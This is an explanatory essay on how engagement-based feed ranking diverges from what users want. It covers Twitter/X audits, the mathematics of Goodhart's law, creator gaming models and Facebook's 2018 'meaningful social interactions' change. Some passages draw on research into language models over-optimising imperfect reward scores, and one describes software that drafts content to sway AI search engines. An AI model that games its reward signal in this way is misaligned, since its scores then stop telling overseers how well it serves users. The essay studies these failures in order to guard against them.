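Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate what Twitter (now X) users engage with from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the two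 sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

The researchers expressed each difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary. Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were angrier (0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD overall). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement feed. They reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, although the researchers had expected the feed to make them happier and less angry.

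Overall, participants wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but this was a poor guide to which political tweets they said they wanted. The small overall preference isn't much of a success for engagement ranking either, since a chronological feed doesn't select tweets for quality.

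Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers largely avoided this problem when they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets.

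This exercise drew on only about 20 tweets per person, around half of them picked by engagement ranking. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured one moment. The ranking also influenced the study's chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. As for lasting effects, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, running for up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on people's hostility towards the other party.

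### Later audits of X

Other audits support parts of this result. According to Milli and colleagues, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) also found that the ranking selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring or tradition, each post expressed, and compared the results with the values users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the values in posts from accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with their own. For the values that X's ranking amplified, the correlation was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a preregistered repeat the Republican figure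 was slightly positive. The study suggests a gap similar to the one in the Twitter audit, on a later version of the system, though it isn't a direct replication because sharing a post's values is different from wanting to see it.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain much of it. People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Under the 2023 formula, X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it causally, and they have little data on individual behaviour. They labelled 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, as in their engagement data generally, they labelled only about 65 replies.

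### Doubts about survey answers

All of these comparisons treat what people say as better evidence than what they do. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because survey answers may not predict it and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Ana might tell a survey that she wants documentaries about waterworks and then never watch one. Respondents also get tired, and Milli and colleagues couldn't rule this out in their own study, which asked people about 20 tweets in a row. Even a considered answer can be ungenerous, as it would be if people prefer a feed with fewer of their political opponents in it.

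In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to build a news feed for an invented person, hoping to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they built contained better sources than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants judged their own feeds more satisfying. However, it is easy to choose worthy articles for an imaginary reader when nobody has to read them. The researchers also left out four people whose preferences and behaviour agreed, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

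How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed one group of participants about what they wanted and used the interviews to generate feeds. These participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. A second group, in a "structured manual" condition, showed no significant preference either way.

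## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap between metric and goal

A proxy metric can track value quite well across a whole library and still be a poor guide to the few items at the top of the list. An item can score unusually high because it is good or because the metric overrates it. Selecting more strictly for high scores usually increases both the value of the chosen items and how much the metric overrates them. How much each increases depends mainly on how large the metric's errors can be and whether they are related to value.

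### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Write an item's score as

M = V + E,

where M is the proxy metric, V is the item's true value to the user, and E is the error, meaning everything else that raises or lowers the score. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A video with V = 0 is then average, and one with V = 2 is better than about 98% of the library.

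The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The video with the highest M out of 10 therefore has an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Since V and E have the same variance, each contributes half of that score on average, so the expected V of the chosen video is about 1.1.

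| Videos to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Expected value of the truly best video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The metric overrates the winner among 1,000 videos by 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the winner among 10. But the winner among 1,000 is also a much better video, so a growing gap between metric and value doesn't mean that selection is making the results worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which discusses the same problem in experiments, separates the overestimate of the chosen option from the loss from not choosing the best one. With 1,000 videos, the overestimate is 2.3 and the loss is only about 0.9.

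Sometimes the overestimate itself costs money, as when an advertising platform bids for ad space based on predicted clicks. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. Two ads both have a true click rate of 0.5, and a model predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each, with equal probability. The predictions are right on average, but the platform picks the ad with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 three times out of four, so the winner's average prediction is 0.55. On a real advertising dataset, uncorrected predictions for the selected ads were consistently off by more than 3%.

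Fan and colleagues' remedy pulls all predictions towards their average without changing their order, so it corrects the bid but doesn't change which ad wins. To improve the choice as well, a system has to shrink less reliable scores more. Suppose a new video scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and an older one scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and 2.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2, so the older video should come first.

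Teams run into the same problem when they choose product changes. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that picking winners from noisy A/B test results inflates their estimated effects. If Marlow releases thirty changes that each appeared to add 1%, the real total gain is probably below the roughly 35% that those estimates compound to.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when normally distributed value and error are related. For a high score m,

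expected value ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of value, b is the variance of error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the metric tends to overrate bad videos. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half found above. If value varies more than error, the fraction is always positive and more selection brings more value. If error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of value. But that metric would be negatively correlated with value across the whole library, so even a small sample of judgements should expose it.

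Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that as selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and value fades among the selected items while their average value keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across the library but only about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand. An engineer who looked only at the top results would see little connection between score and quality, although the selection had worked.

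### When extreme scores come from error

These results depend on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. A score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10. High scores therefore come from a mixture of value and error.

A heavy-tailed distribution makes extreme outcomes much more likely, because the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with thick ends. If the errors follow it, the comparison reverses, and a score of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely to combine a value of 0 with an error of 10 as a value of 5 with an error of 5.

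| Score | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

A score of 3 is reasonable evidence that a video is good, but a score of 20 is almost no evidence, because it almost certainly comes from a rare, very large error. With these heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 10 videos typically scores about 2.5 and has an expected value of 0.9. The highest-scoring of 1,000 typically scores about 12 but has an expected value of only 0.3, so Marlow would do better to choose from fewer videos.

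Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version while studying how developers train language models with imperfect scores. Their theorem requires value and error to be independent, errors to have a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and extreme values to be sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. In symbols, for some p > 1,

tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(E > t) → 0 as t grows,

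where t is the minimum score and P means probability. The average value of items scoring at least t then falls back to the average of all items. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but it means only that very strong selection ends up no better than a random choice.

However, they also prove that if the probability of extreme errors falls faster than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, then strong enough selection achieves any desired level of value. This result also assumes that value and error are independent.

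The effect of stronger optimisation depends heavily on whether a metric's errors are independent of the items' true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the worst items have the largest errors. With one simple choice of settings, items have an average value of 1, but those scoring at least 20 average about 0.0025, so selecting high scorers is far worse than choosing at random. The ranking equivalent would be a library in which the people who make the worst items also write the most misleading titles.

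Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of value can limit the average value that selection can achieve. Kwa and colleagues describe a metric that is exact for items with values below −1 or above 1, but has normally distributed errors for items in between. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the items in between, so very strong selection can't raise the average value above 1.

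### When the metric leaves something out

A ranking formula may also ignore part of what its designers want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a recommender that has four attributes. A is advertising revenue, B is the quality of engagement, C is the diversity of the content, and D is the well-being of the community. The designers' true utility, U, is the sum,

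U = A + B + C + D.

People's attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the attributes compete for a budget:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Because the attributes are squared, each further increase in an attribute uses more of the budget. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The designers included only A and B in the metric because measuring diversity takes a lot of resources and measuring well-being is extremely difficult.

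Suppose the feed starts out diverse and friendly, but earns little, and the system then maximises A + B.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Metric (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After more optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum metric | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because raising A or B uses little budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the budget it uses. For A this is 1/(2A). At the start, the sensitivity is 1/2 for A and 1/14 for C, so moving a little budget from diversity (C) to revenue (A) gains seven times as much utility as it loses. The sensitivities are all equal when every attribute is 5. Beyond that point, every further transfer reduces utility while the metric keeps rising, and the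 final state is worse than the unoptimised feed.

The loss in this example is limited because C and D cannot fall below zero. More generally, if the optimisation converges, every attribute outside the metric ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower one further and use the freed budget to raise the metric.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Utility and resource use must both be continuous and increase with every attribute. For any level of utility, the states that resources allow and that reach at least that level must also form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible with the available resources or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, full optimisation of the metric ends at or below that level if at least one attribute outside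 the metric can fall far enough.

For example, suppose utility is U = A + D, the budget is eᴬ + eᴰ ≤ 2, and A and D both start at 0. If the metric is A alone, A stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) and approaches that limit only as D falls indefinitely. If D can fall to −10, utility ends at about −9.3. If D can fall to −100, the metric ends about 0.00002 higher because it leaves out D, but utility ends 90 points lower, at about −99.3.

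A real feed probably can't become infinitely bad. Diversity, for instance, can't fall any further once everyone is shown the same video over and over. The more practical lesson is the turning point in the four-attribute example, which isn't visible in the metric.

### Limiting the system's impact or changing the metric

One remedy is to hold everything outside the metric at its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the metric measures utility correctly with those attributes fixed, every gain in the metric is an equal gain in utility. But this can rule out improvements. If C and D stay at 7 in the example, they use 98 of the 100 units, so A and B can't both rise above 1 and utility stays at 16. If C and D had started at 5, the system could have raised A and B from 1 to 5, and utility from 12 to 20, without lowering C or D.

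Another remedy is to change the metric as circumstances change. This can't work if the optimiser might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, because the only safe course then is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which sacrifices other attributes only as far as the metric requires. If the metric contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough improvements in it also raise utility. People must then replace the metric or stop the system before the improvements become too large. In the example, people would let the system maximise A + B until all four attributes reached 5.

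Combining the two remedies is enough to reach the best possible state if utility and cost are smooth functions, utility is concave (each extra unit of an attribute helps less) and cost is convex (each extra unit adds more cost). At each step, the metric contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. Starting from a utility of 16, the system could trade C for A until both are 5, which raises utility to 18, and then trade D for B to reach 20.

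To do this, though, the designers need at least a rough measure of well-being to tell which attributes are most and least sensitive, and they left well-being out of the metric because it was so hard to measure. The remedy still helps if they can measure well-being occasionally, though not for every item, and can respond faster than the system changes.

### Four types of Goodhart failure in ranking

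*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures by what causes a metric to stop reflecting its goal. Each cause calls for a different response from a ranking team.

Regressional failure occurs when a system selects noise along with value, as in the normal example above. Suppose Marlow shows each of 1,000 new videos to 100 people, and all of them have a true click rate of 10%. The luckiest will probably get about 20 clicks, and a system that ranks by the raw rate will promote it as if it were twice as good as the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant say no imperfect metric can avoid this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest type to deal with, because statisticians know how to discount an uncertain score.

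Extremal failure occurs when optimisation selects items unlike those from which the team learned how the metric relates to the goal. In Fan and colleagues' advertising system, the training data contain only ads that won earlier auctions, but the live model must score many kinds of ads that nobody has seen. It may give its highest scores to ads unlike any in its training data. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. Marlow could collect some data on unfamiliar candidates by showing a few of them at random.

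Causal failure occurs when a team changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose people who comment on Marlow's videos are also more likely to say their time was well spent, because enjoying a video leads to both. If the team adds a large box asking everyone to comment, comments will rise, but the videos will be no more enjoyable. The same mistake can stop a short-term metric from predicting the long-term outcome it was chosen to predict. More data about commenters won't reveal the mistake, but an experiment that also measures satisfaction might.

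In adversarial failure, someone with a different goal manipulates the metric. A publisher who buys likes for a poor video deliberately adds error to its score, and that error will be largest where the publisher has most to gain. *CHASE* (2026) studies a related case, in which outside agents change the content that a fixed system evaluates. Discounting noisy scores doesn't stop publishers from manipulating them, because publishers can adapt to the new rule. Equilibrium models of creators describe this process.

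The boundaries between the types aren't always clear. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that the adversarial type is very broad. The first objection has some merit, since Goodhart wrote about a regularity collapsing, whereas in the example with normal distributions, value keeps rising in proportion to the score. For engineers, the classification is most useful for choosing a remedy.

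### How well the models fit a real ranking system

A ranker roughly chooses the highest-scoring item from a large pool. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same model for a short-video platform and reports a test of a smaller pool at Snap. Every group had the same ranking policy. The experiment kept the group's share of viewers at 10% but cut the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10%, and viewing time for new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. Having seven times as many creators therefore increased that viewing time by about 14%, so stronger selection was still improving the metric.

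That experiment can't show whether value rose too, since it measured engagement. Shen and colleagues think that how well items match viewers plausibly has a heavy-tailed distribution, partly because popularity is so unequal. But they measure the match by engagement, so the heavy tail could come from value, error or both.

If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, a very high score probably reflects a high true value. This may be the case for product changes. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines whether most gains come from typical changes or from rare, large successes, and reports extremely fat tails in the quality of changes tested at Bing. A team that dismissed every surprisingly good result as an error would therefore discard its best ideas. However, this finding may well not apply to videos.

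Engineers can at least check the metric for heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues checked two models that score the output of language models, and most of the distributions they examined appeared light-tailed. If a metric's distribution is light-tailed, its errors probably are too, since extreme errors would normally produce extreme scores.

A more obvious weak point in Marlow's ranking formula is that the chance of a click can add at most 1 to a score and the chance of a like at most 10, but minutes watched have no comparable limit. If 5% of the people shown an eight-hour recording of rain play it and leave it on all night, it averages 24 minutes per person shown. That adds 12 points, while the documentary's whole score is 0.75. Capping each viewing at 60 minutes reduces the 12 points to 1.5, which still ranks the rain above the documentary. Kwa and colleagues also warn that limiting a score can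 cause its own distortions when the true goal is heavy-tailed, and Marlow's cap would give an excellent three-hour film credit for only its first hour.

The assumption of independent errors looks weakest. A misleading title raises the error and is most useful to someone with a poor video, so value and error will often be related. In experiments from a neighbouring field, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true performance fell as optimisation continued. The scoring models that Kwa and colleagues tested, however, appeared light-tailed. They think performance fell in the earlier study most likely because errors depend on value, but they also say the models in that study may have had heavier tails.

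Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's fixed budget fits some decisions better than others. It fits the choice of videos for Marlow's first screen, where a teaser takes a place that could have gone to a tutorial. It fits less well when the team removes a broken video or improves the search for candidates, since these changes can raise both revenue and satisfaction, especially in a young system with many obvious faults. The trade-offs should matter more once the team has used up such improvements.

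In practice, teams also stop before the maximum that the theorem assumes, and much of the gain in engagement may come early. In a simulation based on Netflix data, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that engagement would fall by 16% if random recommendations replaced the current ones, and by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in what people watched. So the older method captures about three quarters of the gain over random recommendations. Engagement here means the chance that a user plays anything, so the simulation doesn't show how much the remaining quarter is worth to viewers.

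A team can look for the turning point without knowing the distribution of value or error. Marlow could group videos by score, randomly show some from every group, and ask viewers whether their time was well spent. If satisfaction keeps rising up to the highest scores, selecting harder on the same metric is probably still worthwhile. If it levels off or falls, Marlow should select less aggressively or change the metric. The sample has to include the very highest scores, because with heavy-tailed errors the problem doesn't show up below a score of about 3. Marlow also needs to check the diversity of whole feeds separately, since a feed can become monotonous even if every video in it is good.

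## How publishers and creators adapt to the ranking metric

A check like that covers only the videos Marlow has today. Once creators see which videos do well, they make different ones, and the link between score and satisfaction changes.

Suppose Marlow finds that long videos please people more often than short ones. Of 1,000 videos, 200 run for more than ten minutes, and 140 of those (70%) are good. Of the 800 shorter ones, 400 (50%) are good. Length is easy to measure, so Marlow adds a bonus for it to the ranking formula. Creators then stretch 400 of the short videos past ten minutes without making them any better or worse. If they stretch good and bad videos equally often, 57% of long videos are now good, compared with 50% of short ones, so length is a much weaker sign of quality. But creators with bad videos need the bonus more. If 300 of the 400 stretched videos are bad, only 40% of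 long videos are good, compared with 75% of short ones, and the bonus now promotes the worse group.

Google's PageRank scores pages partly by the links between them, which gave publishers a reason to manufacture links. In 2012 Google announced a system called Penguin to combat link spam. Google's guide to its ranking systems also describes one that limits the credit a site gets for a domain name that copies the words of a search, such as "best-places-to-eat-lunch".

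An ordinary A/B test would miss the change in Marlow's library. If Marlow tries the length bonus on 1% of users, creators have little reason to respond, and both groups of users choose from the same videos. Creators respond after the release, when no comparison group is left. Milli and colleagues note in *Choosing the Right Weights* that experiments on producers are difficult to run, partly because they can interfere with a platform's ongoing tests on users.

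### Honest adaptation, imitation and fraud

Some responses to a metric help everyone. If people search Marlow for "dripping tap" and the maker of the tap tutorial puts those words in the title, more of them find the video they need. Google says its reviews system rewards original research. A publisher who responds by testing vacuum cleaners has adapted honestly, but one who describes tests that never took place has imitated quality by supplying the trait the system rewards without the work that used to produce it.

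Some publishers and creators go further and commit fraud by faking the behaviour itself, for instance by buying clicks. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) connects click farms and bots to the way platforms promote items that get engagement early. A few fake clicks at the start can bring real viewers later, and those viewers' clicks make the item's ranking look deserved.

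A platform can fight fraud by identifying fake accounts and discarding their activity. That doesn't work against imitation, because the people who click are real. Requests for comments are a common example. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which creators asked viewers to reply, believing that algorithms promote posts with high engagement. A cook who asks which dish to make next may get useful answers. If the cook instead mispronounces "gnocchi" on purpose, real people leave just as many comments, but Marlow can't learn anything about the recipe from them.

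### A model of quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models competition among creators as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality and its amount of gaming, such as clickbait or provocation. Both raise engagement, but quality pleases users while gaming annoys them, and gaming takes less effort. The platform discards items the user would refuse and shows the remaining item with the highest engagement. That item's creator receives a fixed reward. Every creator's effort is subtracted from their payoff, whether or not their item is shown.

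In the simplest version,

engagement = q + g

utility to the user = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg.

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ is how much effort gaming takes relative to quality, from 0 (none) to just under 1. Users refuse any item with a utility below zero.

In a model with two creators and identical users, where t = 1 and α = 1, a creator who wants more engagement starts with tricks because they take less effort than quality. When the amount of tricks, g, reaches 1, the user's utility is zero. Every further unit of tricks then requires another unit of quality to keep the user from leaving, so the two rise together. Better videos therefore have more sensational titles, because users tolerate more sensationalism when quality is higher.

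Neither creator can settle on a fixed level, because the other would do slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random from a range capped where the cost equals the prize of 1. If tricks are free, the most either will produce is quality q = 1 with tricks g = 2. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the limit is q = 1/3 with g = 4/3, and two thirds of the spending at that limit goes on tricks.

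Working out the averages for the item the user sees gives this table.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Engagement | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When gaming the metric takes more effort, users get lower-quality content. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any number of creators when all users are identical. Creators still have to match their rivals' tricks, and the more effort that takes, the less they can put into quality.

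Random recommendations also leave users better off than engagement ranking. Under a random rule, creators gain nothing from quality or gaming, so they make minimum-effort items, which are still worth 1 to the user. Under engagement ranking, creators make better items but add enough tricks to cancel nearly all the benefit. For identical users, this result holds whenever an item made without effort has positive value. If users differ in their tolerance for tricks, either rule can be better for them.

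Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, although not when users are identical, as they are in the table. The proof uses many types of user with very different tolerances. Each creator does best by aiming at one type and so competes for only a small share of the audience, which is too little to justify investing much in quality. When the platform ranks by quality, all creators compete for the whole audience. A platform can't observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional feedback from users might be enough to gain some of the benefit of ranking by quality.

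They also looked for the link between quality and gaming in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users. They treated an author's anger as a sign of gaming and the number of likes as a sign of quality, and found a correlation of 0.13 between the two in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the link. Likes are themselves engagement, and anger may attract them without making the tweet any better.

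In the model, users know what an item is worth before they consume it. Marlow's viewers find out what the plumber teaser is worth only after clicking, so a creator can win with tricks alone, and engagement ranking probably does worse there than the model predicts. Random ranking probably also does worse than in the model, where it draws only on items that users would accept. A real platform that ranked items at random would still have to keep out spam.

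### Choosing weights when creators respond

Some of the behaviours in a ranking formula are easier to manipulate than others. Milli and colleagues ask how much weight each should get. They call a behaviour value-faithful if it is much more likely on a good item than on a poor one. For users, the best weight is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error.

Suppose that, on a common scale, a good Marlow video scores 3 points higher than a poor one on predicted likes and 2 points higher on predicted clicks. Likes are rarer, so their predictions are noisier, with a standard deviation of 3 compared with 1 for clicks. Each weight should be proportional to the difference in score divided by the variance of the noise, which is 3/9 for likes and 2/1 for clicks. Clicks therefore get six times the weight, even though likes are the better sign of value. With these weights,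 the better of two videos ranks first about 94% of the time, compared with 84% for weights of 3 and 2, which ignore the noise. If Marlow collected enough data to predict likes as accurately as clicks, 3 and 2 would be the right weights.

Creators respond to the weights a platform gives to user behaviours such as clicks and likes. In one model, the effort they put into manipulating a behaviour is proportional to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. If clicks have six times the weight of likes, and likes are ten times as hard to manipulate, creators put 60 times as much effort into clicks. Two competing creators make the same effort, so their order in the ranking stays the same. Users lose nothing, but both creators waste their time. To spare creators that waste, a platform should give more weight to behaviours that are hard to manipulate, even though this doesn't help users.

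That conclusion assumes that both creators are equally able and willing to manipulate the metric, and that manipulation doesn't change the item's value. Neither assumption seems likely to hold on Marlow. A conscientious creator may refuse to write misleading titles, and the other creator then wins with a worse video. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, by contrast, tricks make the item less pleasant, so users are worse off even when all creators use them equally.

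Milli and colleagues also tested their weights on a set of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, ranking the most viewed ones from 2017. They treated the "love" reaction as the sign of value. By that definition, their weights produced more value than those in leaked documents, where every emoji reaction counted as five likes. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the weights weren't designed to achieve either. The publishers had already posted their links, so the test can't show how they would have responded to the new weights.

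### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to CNN's Rachel Metz, Facebook decided in December to refocus its News Feed on a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, saying that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

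Facebook told publishers the general direction of its News Feed change but not the point values behind it. SocialNewsDesk's *Facebook's News Feed Change and Your Newsroom* quotes Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, as warning that pages whose posts people generally didn't react to or comment on could see the biggest losses. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) later reported the point values from internal documents in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. In the point system that Facebook used to measure success, a like counted for 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment for 30, with multipliers based on how closely people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 500 likes earned 500 points, while a post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments earned 620, even if all the comments were angry.

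BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He cited a post about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had its own reasons to object, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Facebook's researchers wrote that parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

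The internal results were mixed. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Data scientists concluded that heavy weighting of reshares made angry voices more prominent and that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts.

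Facebook then reduced some of the weights. One of them, "downstream MSI", raised a post's position if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment or share it again. Facebook removed it for civic and health content in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not release it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition made the metric's problems hard to fix, since a change that removes angry comments will nearly always lower a count of comments. Other internal documents, listed by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a test that reduced the influence of angry reactions and a plan to stop counting bullying and engagement bait towards MSI. In August 2021,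 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s account. Its spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The memos contained a much narrower claim, that publishers had changed what they posted. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which was why Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the series of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders.

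The evidence for that smaller claim is fairly good, because publishers and parties in several countries independently described the same incentive. How much the change increased anger across Facebook is less clear. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had risen, but such figures can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of a tense period in politics.

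Meta, Facebook's parent company, now describes the Feed differently. Its *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a system that orders about 500 posts from a person's friends, pages and groups by how valuable and relevant that person will probably find them. The system's predictions include how likely someone is to scroll past a post and how long they will stay on an outside website after following a link. The listed signals still include the number of comments on a post. Meta also says that negative interactions can move a post down, whereas the 2018 point system gave an angry comment the same 30 points as a kind one.

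### AI-written content and bought engagement

Language models have made it much cheaper to imitate what ranking systems reward than it was when content farms paid people to write for search engines. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), a paper about a commercial product, describes software that looks for topics on which AI search engines overlook a brand and then drafts articles on them. The paper does not test whether these articles make AI search engines cite the brand more often, leaving that to a later trial.

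*CHASE* simulates what happens when many publishers do this repeatedly. One language model ranks documents, and a statistical model picks out the five traits that best distinguish the top tenth. A second language model then rewrites about 29% of the other documents to have those traits, and a third judges quality. After 20 rounds, resemblance to the top-ranked documents correlated less with quality in all six subject areas. The correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for web pages, but by only 0.02 for books. As a control, the researchers repeated the simulation in three of the areas with randomly chosen traits. The correlation fell much less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result.

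In the simulation, the documents' average quality generally held up, barely changing in several areas and rising in retail. But the ranking became worse at picking out the good ones, which it had done only modestly well from the start. The simulation kept the same ranking model throughout, while a real search engine keeps changing its system in response.

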